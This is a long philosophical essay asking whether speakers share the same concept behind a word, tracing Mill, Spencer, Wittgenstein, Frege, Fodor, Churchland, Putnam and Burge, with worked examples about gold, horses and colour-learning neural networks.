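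The nature of the nucleus is less clear. In his book on the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton, Mill wrote that we can only be conscious of the attributes in a concept as part of a larger representation. He also wrote that, if we concentrate hard enough, we may for a moment think of nothing but those attributes. Means, in *Nominalism*, a discussion note in the journal *Mind*, wrote that he could not reconcile the two statements. He asked why, if we can think of the attributes alone for a moment, we can't do so again whenever we meet an object that has them. The account in the note on general names can hold either way, because the nucleus could be a part of the idea that we attend to without ever thinking of it alone. But then we have to attend to the right part, and Anna would have to attend to the same part as Ben.

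### Is the attribute the same, or only exactly like?

Mill said that the nucleus was the same in different minds. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had already objected to Mill's use of the word "same" in a dispute about logic. Mill held that the argument "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal" is valid because things which coexist with the same thing coexist with one another. The attributes of a man always go with mortality, and Socrates has those attributes, so he has mortality too.

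Spencer, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), replied that Socrates has attributes like those of other men, not the same attributes. He could quote Mill's own warning, elsewhere in the *Logic*, that people say "the same" when they mean "exactly alike", as when two persons are ill of the same disease. If that is a misuse, so is saying that two men have the same humanity. Spencer concluded that the argument involves at least four elements, where Mill had counted three: the attributes of the men we already know about, the mortality that went with them, the attributes of Socrates, and the mortality we infer for him. On Spencer's analysis, we recognize that one relation is like another, much as we find the fourth term of a proportion.

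Mill answered in a footnote in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, at the end of the third section of Book II, Chapter 2, *Of Ratiocination, or Syllogism*. The note appears in the seventh edition (1868) and in a later one. In it, Mill called the question "merely one of language". Neither he nor Spencer believed that an attribute was a real thing that exists on its own. Both took it to be a way of naming our sensations, or the sensations we expect, in relation to the object that causes them, so they were only discussing which way of talking was better.

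Mill had several reasons for preferring his own view. If Socrates and Alcibiades have different humanities because they give us different sensations, then Socrates will have a different humanity in half an hour, because he will give us new sensations then. And if "man" connoted one thing in John and another in William, it would have no general meaning. Spencer could only say that the similarity of the feelings gives the name its meaning. Mill replied that the attribute *is* that similarity. If a hundred sensations are indistinguishable, we should speak of one resemblance between them, not a hundred resemblances that resemble one another. He then offered to restate his principle in terms of *types* of sensation.

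Spencer had also objected that the earlier cases, such as the men whose deaths show that men are mortal, need not still exist. Mill replied that Spencer had misread him, because by coexistence he meant belonging to the same subject, at whatever time. Being born without teeth and having thirty-two as an adult coexist in this sense because both can be true of the same man, though at different times.

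Mill seems to be right that the dispute is verbal as long as the likeness is exact. If A is exactly like B and B is exactly like C, then A is exactly like C, so exactly similar things fall into distinct groups, and it does no harm to say that everything in a group has one attribute. But a chain of approximate likenesses can link things that are not alike. In a row of brown horses running from nearly black to nearly yellow, each horse can be hardly distinguishable from its neighbours, and there may be no one colour that they all have.

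Spencer called the attributes of Socrates "essentially like" those of other men, and did not claim that the likeness was always exact. In his next chapter he reserved "equal" for simple things such as lengths and weights, and wrote that we call complex things "like" because they are rarely if ever equal in every particular. He therefore thought that ordinary deduction differs only in degree from reasoning by analogy, and that the less alike the cases are, the weaker the conclusion. This disagreement is about how good an inference is, so choosing better words won't settle it. Mill could say that the differences between men all fall outside the nucleus, but that assumes there is a nucleus in which they match exactly.

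Suppose Ben shouts that there is a horse in the lane. Anna knows that horses kick, and concludes that this one may kick. If "horse" has one meaning for both of them, her reasoning is as sound as Mill's about Socrates. On Spencer's analysis, she knows that kicking goes with the attributes *she* associates with the word, and Ben has told her that the animal has the attributes *he* associates with it. Her conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the match between the two sets of attributes. If Ben also says "horse" when he sees a large goat, her reasoning is faulty in a way she could not have noticed.

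Mill's own principles make it hard for him to say that the nucleus in Anna's mind and the nucleus in Ben's are one thing. In the warning that Spencer quoted, Mill said it is incorrect to speak of an object giving two people the same feeling. Means also quoted him as saying that two people cannot have the same feeling in the sense in which they can sit at the same table. (Means thought it would be easy to show from Mill's writings that he used "same" in the sense he condemned, but excused him because he could hardly have used it in any other.) So a nucleus that is "always the same" in different minds must be two exactly similar nuclei, one in each mind. Although Mill calls them one, he still holds the private-ideas view rather than the shared-concept view, with the added claim that one part of the ideas matches perfectly.

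The claim is also difficult to check. When Mill ascribes whiteness to snow, he means only that one of the sensations he gets from snow is the sensation of white. *Mill's System of Logic* calls this level of his empiricism phenomenalism, the reduction of all experience to sensations, feelings and other states of consciousness. If attributes come down to types of sensation, then whether Anna's nucleus matches Ben's depends partly on whether their sensations are of the same type, and neither can have the other's sensations.

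### What would guarantee a nucleus?

Mill gave a reason to expect different people's ideas to overlap. He wrote that people who use the same name will all include the class attributes in their ideas, "provided they employ it with a precise adherence to the meaning". This proviso removes most of the guarantee. If Anna and Ben already adhere to one precise meaning, their ideas will agree about it, but the question was how they came to share that meaning.

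The other support for the nucleus is association. Features that accompany a name every time become closely tied to it, while those that vary form only a weak tie, which competing associations keep breaking. Anna has seen bay horses and grey horses, so she doesn't tie the word "horse" to any one colour. This is plausible, but it makes the nucleus depend on what each person happens to have seen. Nearly every horse Ben has seen had a rider. For him the saddle is about as constant as the mane, so association alone should make a saddle part of the meaning of "horse". When he sees a horse without a saddle and somebody tells him that it is a horse too, the correction will teach him that a saddle isn't part of the meaning, which association could not have done.

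Association also fails to pick out the right features among those that really are constant. Mill said that a quality need not be part of a name's meaning even if every member of the class has it. Every horse presumably has a heart, but someone could know what "horse" means without ever having thought about hearts. Mill added that the relevant attributes are the ones for which the name was chosen, or "at all events, which guide us in the application of it". But people can use different features to identify the same objects, as Locke's observers of gold did. If Anna and Ben rely on different features, then Mill's two tests for the nucleus, being common to all minds and guiding the use of the name, give different results.

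Wittgenstein's point about games raises a more basic doubt about whether all the things a name applies to share any attributes. In sections 65 to 71 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks the reader to compare board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests, and to look at them instead of assuming that they must have something in common. Many of them involve winning and losing, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is not trying to beat anyone. Some take skill and some take luck, and skill at chess differs from skill at tennis. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but not competitive. As one moves from group to group, some likenesses disappear and others appear.

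He called these *family resemblances*, because members of a family resemble one another in the same overlapping way, in build, facial features, eye colour, gait and temperament. He also compared such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if no single fibre runs through its whole length. He thought it was only playing with words to say that games do have something in common because each has at least one of the overlapping features.

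Mill knew of such words. He complained in the *Logic* that names creep from one subject to another until the things they denote may have no attribute in common. He thought this was a defect that philosophers should repair by giving such words a definite connotation. Wittgenstein thought they needed no repair. We can draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose, but people used the word "game" before anyone drew one. He also pointed out that people could usefully pace out a distance before anyone had fixed the length of a pace at 75 centimetres.

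An obvious objection is that any two things are alike in some respect, so if overlapping likenesses were enough, a name should spread to everything. Chess is like a battle, in that two sides manoeuvre for advantage, but nobody concludes that a battle is a game. Plato warned in the *Sophist* that resemblance is very slippery, and wanted to base each class on some definite fact instead. The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum added in 1965 that even the comparison with families fails to support the theory. People belong to a family by descent, which their faces don't show, so a stranger who has the family nose is not thereby a cousin. "Horse" may well be like this, since a horse is an animal born of horses, however odd it looks.

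Wittgenstein thought that people need more than likenesses to sort things under a name. To explain what a game is, he says, we describe some games and add that these *and similar things* are games. We intend the learner to take the examples in a certain way, and we correct him if he doesn't. If parents ask someone to show the children a game and he teaches them to gamble with dice, the parents might say they didn't mean that sort of game, even though they hadn't thought of dice when they asked. This answers the charge that the word would spread to everything, because people stop it from spreading. But it means that the limits of the class come from how people teach and correct one another, and that resemblance only partly explains why their corrections are easy to follow.

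Wittgenstein's examples are about the things under a name, but Mill's nucleus must also be common to the ideas of the people who use the name. Either condition can fail while the other holds. Anna and Ben might have exactly similar ideas of a game, with the same gaps, even if games have nothing in common. Or every sample of gold might have the same properties, while no property is part of everyone's idea of gold.

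### Five speakers and no common feature

Take five people and five properties of gold. Gold is yellow (a), it is heavy (b), it melts (c), it bends under the hammer without breaking (d), and it does not tarnish (e). Each person's idea contains three of these:

- Anna: {a, b, c}
- Ben: {b, c, d}
- Clara: {c, d, e}
- Dan: {d, e, a}
- Eve: {e, a, b}

We can measure how far two of these ideas match by dividing the number of features they share by the number of distinct features across the two. Anna and Ben share b and c out of four features (a, b, c and d), so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Anna and Clara share only c out of five, so their overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The full results are as follows.

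| | Anna | Ben | Clara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Ben** | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Clara** | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Dan** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| **Eve** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |

Five pairs of speakers have an overlap of 0.5 and the other five have 0.2, so any two speakers agree on something. But each feature occurs in only three of the five ideas, so no four speakers have a feature in common. Mill's nucleus is therefore empty, and if the meaning of "gold" is the part that is constant in every mind, "gold" has no meaning for this group.

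Suppose also that each person applies the word to anything that has all three features they associate with it. As long as gold is the only metal they handle, they will agree about every object, because gold has all five properties. An observer who followed Mill might wrongly infer from their agreement that they had a nucleus in common. But they would disagree about a lump of lead. It is heavy, it melts and it bends, so Ben would call it gold, while the other four would not.

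Mill might reply that each pair of people has its own nucleus, even if the whole group doesn't. Then Anna and Ben would mean "heavy and melts" when they talk to each other, and Ben and Clara would mean "melts and bends". But the meaning of Ben's word would then change depending on whom he was talking to. And if Anna tells Ben something about gold, Ben tells Clara and Clara tells Dan, the same meaning can't be passed along, because no feature belongs to all four of their ideas. Anna and Dan both think of gold as yellow, but Ben and Clara don't, so they couldn't have passed that on. Mill could instead say that the name means whichever features most of the group include in their ideas. But each feature is included by three of the five people, so the name would mean all five features, and nobody in the group has an idea of gold that includes them all.

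The size of the overlap doesn't show whether there is a nucleus, either. Suppose another five speakers each have three features, one that all five share and two that are peculiar to that speaker. Any two of them share one of the five features they have between them, so every overlap is 0.2, lower than the average of 0.35 in Anna's group. Yet only the second group has a nucleus. Averaging the overlaps between pairs would therefore rank the groups the wrong way round for Mill's purposes.

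The example is enough to refute the inference from "every two speakers match in part" to "there is a part in which all speakers match", but it shows only that the inference can fail. Real ideas have many more features, some of which matter more than others, and the ideas behind an ordinary word may have a good deal in common across all its users, as those behind "triangle" surely do. The example also makes things easier for the overlap view by giving Anna's "heavy" and Ben's "heavy" the same letter, which an opponent will say assumes a shared concept.

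A public rule could give the group some of the common meaning it lacks. Suppose the town sets up an assay office that posts a list of all five properties and counts a lump as gold only if it passes the test for each. No speaker's own idea includes more than three of the properties, but anyone can bring a doubtful lump to the office. Before the rule, Ben's statement that the lead was gold was true by his idea and false by Anna's, and it was hard to say that they really disagreed, but under the rule he is mistaken. His three features, like everyone else's, become a rough guide to what the office will count as gold.

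The choice of rule still matters. If the office required only four of the five properties, it would have to accept platinum, which is heavy, melts, bends and keeps its shine. A jeweller might object to that result, but the rule would still be public and everyone could follow it.

This rule gives the group a common standard without giving them a common idea. It preserves much of what Mill wanted, since he spoke of attributes that people "expressly or tacitly" recognize as the foundation of a class, and the group recognizes them expressly by posting a list on the wall. But he also held that these attributes were in every user's mind, and the rule does not put them there. Anna can now rely on Ben's certified gold without knowing which properties he thinks of, and for the same reason she can learn less about his mind from his correct use of the word.

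The list contains general names such as "yellow" and "heavy", and the townspeople's ideas of these may match only in part. The office could replace the list with a sample bar and rule that gold is whatever is the same stuff as the bar. People would then need to know in which respects a thing has to be like the bar, since its length and stamp don't matter. A newcomer looking at the bar is in much the same position as someone looking at Berkeley's inch of black line, and has to learn from the others what the bar stands for.

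## Must two speakers have the same concept to understand each other?

An assay office can settle which lumps count as gold, but people contradict one another every day about matters that no institution settles. Frege thought such disagreement was enough to prove that what people disagree about is not an idea in anybody's mind. If he was right, the overlap view fails however closely people's ideas match.

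### Frege's argument from disagreement

Frege's list of ideas, quoted in *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (Rousse, 2015), covers sense impressions, creations of the imagination, feelings, moods, inclinations and wishes. He used "thought" instead for what a statement expresses, which can be true or false. If Anna and Ben both judge that there is a horse in the lane, there are two acts of thinking but, on his view, only one thought.

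In his essay "The Thought" (1918) he used Pythagoras' theorem as an example. Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. Every idea belongs to exactly one person. Ben cannot have Anna's headache or her mental picture of a triangle, though he may have one just like it.
2. Suppose that the theorem is an idea.
3. Then there is no such thing as *the* theorem. There is Anna's theorem, which belongs to her mind, and Ben's, which belongs to his.
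4. Two people contradict each other only if one of them rejects the very thing that the other accepts.
5. So if Anna accepts her theorem and Ben rejects his, they have not contradicted each other.
6. But people do contradict each other about mathematics, and they also check and extend each other's proofs.
7. So the theorem is not an idea.

Frege wrote that if thoughts were ideas, a dispute about truth would be like two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket (quoted in *Frege on sense and reference*, University of Notre Dame course notes).

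The weak point is the fourth premise. Suppose Anna's theorem and Ben's are two things but exactly alike. Each is then true if triangles are the same certain way. If Anna accepts hers and Ben rejects his, one of them must be wrong, which is all that most people mean by a contradiction. The comparison with banknotes is misleading because a perfect forgery can look just like a genuine note but differ in where it was printed, whereas the truth of both theorems depends on the same triangles.

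Frege had another argument against this. In a manuscript of 1897, part of which appears in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he compared events in a mind or brain to eddies in a river. He thought it would be absurd to call an eddy true, or to say that it contradicts another eddy. But an eddy is not about anything, and ideas might be more like photographs. Two photographs of the lane at noon, one with a horse in it and one without, cannot both be accurate, although they are separate pieces of paper. Frege would have objected that we cannot define truth as agreement with reality, because to apply the definition we would have to decide whether it is *true* that the idea agrees. Perhaps he was right that nobody can define truth, but it doesn't follow that ideas can't be accurate.

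So the argument leaves open whether people have exactly similar ideas, but it is a stronger objection to the claim that their ideas match only in part. When Ben called the lump of lead "gold" and Anna denied it, each was right by his or her own idea, so it was hard to find anything they disagreed about. Anyone who holds the overlap view has to say how many ordinary disagreements are like this one.

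### The Moon through a telescope

If what we judge is not an idea, it also doesn't seem to be simply the object we are talking about. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. It was a discovery that the morning star is the evening star, and nobody needed to discover that the evening star is the evening star. Frege concluded that an expression has a *sense*, which is the way it presents something, as well as a *reference*, the thing it presents. A thought is the sense of a whole statement. (Confusingly, he kept the word "concept" for what a predicate such as "is a horse" refers to. What the shared-concept view calls a concept is closer to a Fregean sense.)

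Frege explained the difference between sense, reference and idea by imagining someone looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina to the idea. The image inside the telescope shows the Moon from only one position, but several people can observe it, while each has their own retinal image.

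This allows ideas to vary. Frege wrote in *On Sense and Reference* (1892) that a painter, a rider and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with the name "Bucephalus". Even one person can connect different ideas with the same sense at different times. In Frege's telescope analogy, Anna's wet mare and Ben's cavalry charge would correspond to retinal images, which can be very different for two people looking through the same telescope.

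In a footnote to "On Sense and Reference", Frege admitted that speakers may attach different senses to the same name. One person may take "Aristotle" to mean the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander the Great, and another may take it to mean the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira. The statement that Aristotle was born in Stagira then expresses a different thought for each of them. Frege said we can tolerate such differences as long as the reference is the same, though they should not occur in a perfect language. He was stricter in "The Thought", where he imagined two people who know different facts about a Dr Lauben and do not know that they are talking about the same man. He concluded that, as far as this name goes, they do not speak the same language.

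The same can happen with a general name. Locke's observers identify gold in different ways, so by Frege's standard they probably attach different senses to the word. Frege's theory therefore explains disagreement very well in mathematics, where definitions can fix the senses, but less well in everyday talk about gold.

### How does anyone grasp a thought?

Frege held that thoughts belong to a "third realm". According to *The Extremely Special Third Realm*, from Whereof One Can Speak, he thought that they cannot be perceived with the senses, like ideas, and do not need to be in anyone's mind, like trees and houses. For Frege, we discover thoughts rather than create them. Burge (1992), in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, cites Frege's comparison with a geographer, who does not create a sea by drawing a line around part of the ocean and calling it the Yellow Sea.

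Burge reads Frege as a Platonist about thoughts, who held that they are timeless, outside space, and unable to cause anything. Anna, however, thinks at a particular time and with a particular brain. It is hard to see how something that cannot affect her can make a difference to what she thinks. Frege recognized this difficulty, and Rousse quotes him as calling the grasping of thoughts "perhaps the most mysterious" process of all. He also thought that logic could do without an explanation of it.

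Frege came back to the question when he discussed perception. Two people see a tree in the same place, though their retinal images differ. Frege inferred that seeing a tree requires not only visual impressions but also something we do not sense. Without this "non-sensible something", he wrote, everyone would remain shut up in an inner world. Scholars disagree about what he meant. Wolfgang Malzkorn took it to be a faculty that turns impressions into perceptions, and thought that we grasp thoughts by means of ideas. Rousse thinks it is a capacity we exercise in using language, above all our ability to tell an assertion from an expression of feeling. Anna and Ben contradict each other if she says the tree is over there and he says it is a mirage, but not if she sighs and he groans.

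Burge finds in Frege a bolder answer to the worry that grasping a thought is suspect because, unlike seeing, it involves no causal contact. Seeing that there is a tree means believing something, and believing something already means grasping a thought, so we cannot trust perception while rejecting the grasp of thoughts. The argument is clever, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that beliefs involve objects in a third realm.

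Neither reading fully supports the shared-concept view. If Burge is right, Anna and Ben can grasp the same thought, but they might instead be grasping two different thoughts in the third realm without knowing it, just as they might have been thinking of two different universals. If Rousse is right, we should not picture thoughts as objects, and talk of a common thought redescribes our practice of asserting things and contradicting each other. This is much less mysterious, but it means the common thought can't explain how contradiction is possible.

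### Fodor's requirement that concepts be public

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to explain shared concepts without a third realm. In *Concepts* (1998) he took concepts to be particular things in particular minds, but he also required them to be public, meaning that many people can have concepts of the same type. His reason was that we explain what people do by psychological generalizations such as "thirsty people look for water". If everybody had a different concept of water, this generalization would be true of at most one person, because everyone else would be looking for something slightly different.

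Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, rejected the obvious reply that the concepts need only be similar. They argued that similarity cannot replace identity in a theory of meaning, which they expected to do four things: give the conditions under which statements are true, explain how the meanings of words combine, identify what a good translation preserves, and explain behaviour by beliefs and desires.

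Their example for truth was "Nixon is dead". A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state much like death, but he is not dead. Aiming only for rough truth doesn't help, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. For combination, they pointed out that similarity does not carry over from one case to the next. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions. Translation fails for the same reason if the translator has to build endlessly many sentences from a finite dictionary. For behaviour, their example was a landscape with a tiger in it, which may be very similar to one without, though it matters a great deal whether someone notices the difference.

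I think the Nixon example fails as an objection to the overlap view, or at least to the version that matters for Anna and Ben. On that version, Anna and Ben can each have a definite idea of being dead, and the two ideas are similar. Ben's word "dead" need not apply to anything vaguely like being dead. Meanings can also combine without difficulty within each head, as Ben's idea of brown does with his idea of a horse. The trouble comes when he speaks to Anna. Suppose that for each word there is a 95 percent chance that they would apply it in the same way in the case at hand, and that the chances are independent. For a sentence of ten such words, the chance that they match on all of them is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. In real conversation the chances are not independent, and people ask when something sounds odd. But the calculation explains why small differences in ideas could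 matter more in a long sentence than in a short one.

### Does similarity need something identical?

The more serious objection is that to measure how similar two ideas are, we need particular respects in which to compare them, because any two things are similar in some respect.

 

In the example of the five speakers and their gold, Anna's "heavy" and Ben's "heavy" counted as one feature. If that is because both speakers have the concept of heaviness, the comparison depends on a shared concept after all. If their ideas of heaviness are also only similar, they must be similar in some further respects, and the same question arises about those respects.

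Fodor and Lepore added that people's concepts may not even have the same number of dimensions. Suppose Anna and Ben each rate rocks from 0 to 1 on hardness and weight, and both give them 0.9 for hardness and 0.7 for weight. But Ben also has a scale for how alive things are, and he puts rocks at 0.8. On the two scales they share, the distance between their concepts is zero. If we give Anna's rocks a 0 for liveliness, the distance is 0.8. If having no view differs from believing that rocks are lifeless, there is no distance to calculate. We can't determine which answer is right from geometry alone. Their more ordinary example is that one person may locate Nebraska partly by its distance from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara.

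This is a good objection to treating similarity as an easy solution, but it does not establish that speakers must share concepts. Fodor and Lepore acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory account of identical content either, and that the difficulties were much the same. We would need a distinction between meaning and fact to separate the beliefs that belong to Anna's concept of Nebraska from the other things she knows about the place, and they doubted anybody could draw one.

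### Churchland's answer, and an experiment with colours

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space of neural states. For example, a brain might represent a face by the activity of a group of cells. Each face is then a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and similar faces are close together. This lets us measure distances within one brain, but we don't yet have a way to compare a point in Anna's brain with a point in Ben's, because their brains have different cells.

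In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) suggested comparing the distances between representations instead of matching the dimensions. Take three colour samples, and suppose that in one network the distance from red to yellow is 1, from yellow to blue 2.5, and from red to blue 3. If the distances in another network are 2, 5 and 6, the colours form the same pattern at twice the size. The correlation between the two lists of distances is 1, whatever each network's dimensions stand for and however many there are. Rotating, shifting or mirroring one of the spaces makes no difference.

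They tried this on small artificial neural networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four forms, which stood in for the sense organs of four species. The "real" form used 12 numbers between 0 and 1 to describe how much light a sample reflected at different wavelengths. The "binary" form converted these numbers into 96 ones and zeros, and the "gaussian" form spread each number over five units. The "sequential" form gave only the sample's place in the list, so sample 345 became 0.3, 0.4, 0.5. This still carried some information about colour, because the list started with all the reds, then all the yellows, and so on.

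Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks for each form of input, each from a different random starting point. They recorded the activity of each network's three hidden units, which lie between its input and output, for 627 samples. They then calculated the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of samples, which gave 196,251 distances per network. These distances had correlations above 0.87 between networks with the same form of input. The correlations were above 0.8 across the real, binary and gaussian forms, and somewhat lower between these and the sequential form.

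In a follow-up experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Networks with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 when given the same form of input. But the correlation between networks with real inputs and networks with sequential inputs was only about 0.3, which they attributed to shorter training. They published a longer account of the work in 2000, and Churchland welcomed it as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

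Two systems can be similar without having identical internal dimensions. To establish that they are similar, we need a common list of things outside them, because we have to know that a point in one network and a point in the other are responses to the same sample. Such a list isn't a shared concept, since two people can look at the same paint chip without agreeing about anything.

The results are less impressive than the method. The real and gaussian inputs were almost perfectly correlated before any learning took place, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so these networks started from rather similar inputs. Only the sequential networks had very different inputs, and they matched the others worst. All the networks also had to separate the same five colours, which by itself would make some of their distances agree. Townsend (2023) extended the method to simple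 face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories can vary from one network to another.

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused the dimensions of a network, which are the activities of its units, with the dimensions of meaning, which are properties such as hardness. They argued that similar brain states need not have similar contents. This warning is fair, because a network for colours and a network for smells might happen to have the same pattern of distances, and that would not make red a smell. But their example of the lively rocks is less of a problem for comparing distances than for comparing coordinates. If Ben thinks rocks are lively, he presumably places them closer to turtles than Anna does, so the correlation will drop if the list includes both rocks and turtles, though it may not change at all if the list includes no animals.

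So the score depends on what we ask about. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that the experiments do not meet Fodor and Lepore's objection about people with different histories and beliefs. The networks had learned only five colours, so they had no other beliefs to differ about. Researchers have since compared much larger networks in related ways, but even a high score still depends on the set of items tested.

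### Communicating without the same content

Perhaps understanding does not require identical content, but a well-known example from Brian Loar (1976) suggests that it requires more than thinking of the same person. Two men have just been talking about someone they see on the train every morning. They do not realize that he is also the man being interviewed on television. One of them says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, but the other thinks he means the man on the train. They have the same person in mind, and the hearer's new belief is true if the speaker's is, but the hearer has misunderstood.

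So getting the reference right is not enough for understanding. In *The Sense of Communication* (1995), Richard Heck argued that it doesn't follow that speaker and hearer must think of the man in the same way. Their ways of thinking have to be related closely enough for the hearer to gain knowledge from what he hears, not just a belief that is true by luck. This fits Frege's remark about Aristotle. Anna can learn from Ben that Aristotle was born in Stagira even if they would explain differently who Aristotle was, as long as it is no accident that they mean the same man.

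Martín Abreu Zavaleta went further in *Communication and Variance* (2021). He argued that for nearly every utterance, no two people take the same proposition to be its truth conditions, and that conversations can succeed anyway. A small difference in how two people apply a word is enough to make them differ in this way. If Anna would count a stillborn foal as a horse and Ben would not, they disagree about which circumstances would make "There is a horse in the barn" true. If Ben says this only to get Anna to shut the door, the conversation can succeed despite the difference.

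On this approach, communication succeeds when the hearer's idea draws the distinctions that the occasion requires. This also partly answers the tiger example. A small difference can be crucial, so we can't use a general score to decide whether two ideas are similar enough, but people usually know the purpose of their conversation and can ask questions. A rider buying a horse from Ben needs a closer match to Ben's idea than a motorist Ben is waving down.

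Fodor's generalization about thirsty people still holds in a weaker form, because their ideas of water can differ as long as nearly all of those ideas lead them to the tap. On this approach, people who think they agree may still disagree about cases that have not come up.

### Meanings outside the head

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that Frege and his opponents were both wrong to look for meaning in what a speaker grasps or has in mind. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was roughly that of a large deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

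He can rely on a division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold and some sell it, but only a few can tell it from other metals, and the rest rely on those few when it matters. The assay office also worked this way, but the town had to set it up. Putnam thought that every language community already has such arrangements.

His other example does not depend on experts. Imagine a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but another compound, which Putnam called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. If we ignore the fact that human bodies are largely water, a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth would have had the same images, habits and beliefs about what each called "water". Putnam held that the man on Earth was nevertheless talking about H2O and his double about XYZ. If so,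 what a speaker's words denote depends partly on the stuff around him, not only on what is in his head.

Burge carried the argument from words to beliefs in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). In his example, a man with arthritis knows a good deal about it, including that he has had it for years, that it is in his wrists and that it hurts. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it in his thigh. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

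Burge then imagined the man with exactly the same body and history, but in a community where people also applied "arthritis" to this kind of pain in the thigh. What he told the doctor would have been true there, and the belief he expressed would not have been about arthritis, because nobody in that community has the concept. So two men who are alike on the inside can have different beliefs because the people around them use a word differently.

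This makes good sense of the conversation at the surgery. Patient and doctor disagree about arthritis, and the patient is wrong. If "arthritis" had stood for the patient's own idea, as Locke thought words do, he would have been right about that idea and had no reason to give way.

Those who think that content depends only on what is inside the head have a reply to each example. John Searle pointed out that Putnam's ideas of elms and beeches differ, since Putnam knows that elms are not beeches. They can add that his idea of an elm includes being the tree that experts call "elm". Deference to experts is then part of the private idea, which picks out elms through them. Similarly, the doubles on the two planets may both think of water as the liquid in the lakes around here. This is one idea, which applies to different liquids because "here" refers to a different place for each double.

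In the medical case, an internalist can say that the patient has his own concept, which covers pains in joints and thighs, and a false belief about what the word "arthritis" means, so the doctor has corrected only his English. Burge anticipated this reply. He thought that we have no good reason to reinterpret everyone who only partly understands a word, and that the patient himself would say he had been wrong about his disease. That seems true of most patients. But the internalist is right that to explain why the man was worried about his thigh, we need to know how he conceived of his illness, and the doctor's concept of arthritis doesn't tell us that.

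Joey Pollock raised a related difficulty in 2015. If people can misunderstand the content of their own beliefs, they can share a content and still fail to understand each other. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he has arthritis, and the patient, not knowing that arthritis affects only joints, rubs ointment on his thigh. In one sense he has received the doctor's message exactly, but we would not say that he had understood it.

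### A mule in the lane

Suppose the animal in the lane is a mule. Ben, who has looked at it in good light, says there is a horse out there, and Anna says there isn't.

If the two speakers attach the same Fregean sense to "horse", they contradict each other and Ben is mistaken. If Ben's sense covers mules, they only appear to disagree. Frege's theory explains what a real disagreement is, but it does little to help us tell whether this is one. For the disagreement to be real, they must understand the word in the same way, though their mental pictures can differ to any degree.

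Fodor thought that a concept's content depends on its causal connections to things in the world. On this view, Ben can have the concept of a horse whatever he believes about horses, as long as his concept is connected to them in the right way. His judgment about the mule counts as a mistake if mules trigger his concept only because horses do. But if he has always treated mules and horses alike, it is unclear whether his concept was ever of horses alone.

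On the overlap view, Anna and Ben may both be right by their own ideas. They can still find something to disagree about by moving to other words, such as whether the animal's father was a donkey, as long as their ideas of "father" and "donkey" match. The view accounts well for how such arguments go in practice, where each side lists features until one says "Oh, if *that's* what you mean". It explains less well why Ben should feel that he has been corrected.

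Putnam and Burge can explain that. "Horse" does not apply to mules in the language Ben speaks, whatever he has in mind, so he is wrong and Anna is right. Of these accounts, theirs allows people's private ideas to differ the most. People may even understand the word differently, within limits. If Ben thought that a horse was a kind of weather, we would hesitate to say that he believed there was a horse in the lane.

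For the same reason, their account makes it easy for Anna to know what Ben believes but hard for her to know much about his mind. Before they argued about the mule, she could have reported his beliefs about horses correctly for years without knowing that he counted mules as horses.

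## How much do people's ideas behind the same word differ?

Anna learned that Ben counts mules as horses only because a mule turned up in the lane. Psychologists can look for such differences systematically by asking hundreds of people the same questions about a word and comparing the answers. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this for some ordinary words and tried to estimate how many different ideas people have behind each one.

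### Counting ideas of a penguin

Their first experiment had 1,799 online participants in the United States. Half of them judged ten animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale) and half judged ten politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Joe Biden. Each participant was assigned one target word, so each word had about 90 people. Someone assigned "finch" would say whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin, and do the same for all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. Each question came up twice, and each time participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, so they weren't answering at random.

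Marti and colleagues then sorted the people who had the same word into groups with similar answers. They used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, which does not fix the number of groups in advance. In the usual illustration, customers enter a restaurant one by one. Each either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or takes an empty one. With the researchers' setting, the tenth customer takes an empty table with probability 1/10 and the ninetieth with probability 1/90. Before the answers are considered, a few large groups are therefore more probable than many small ones. The participants' answers can outweigh this, because a grouping scores higher if people in the same group answer alike.

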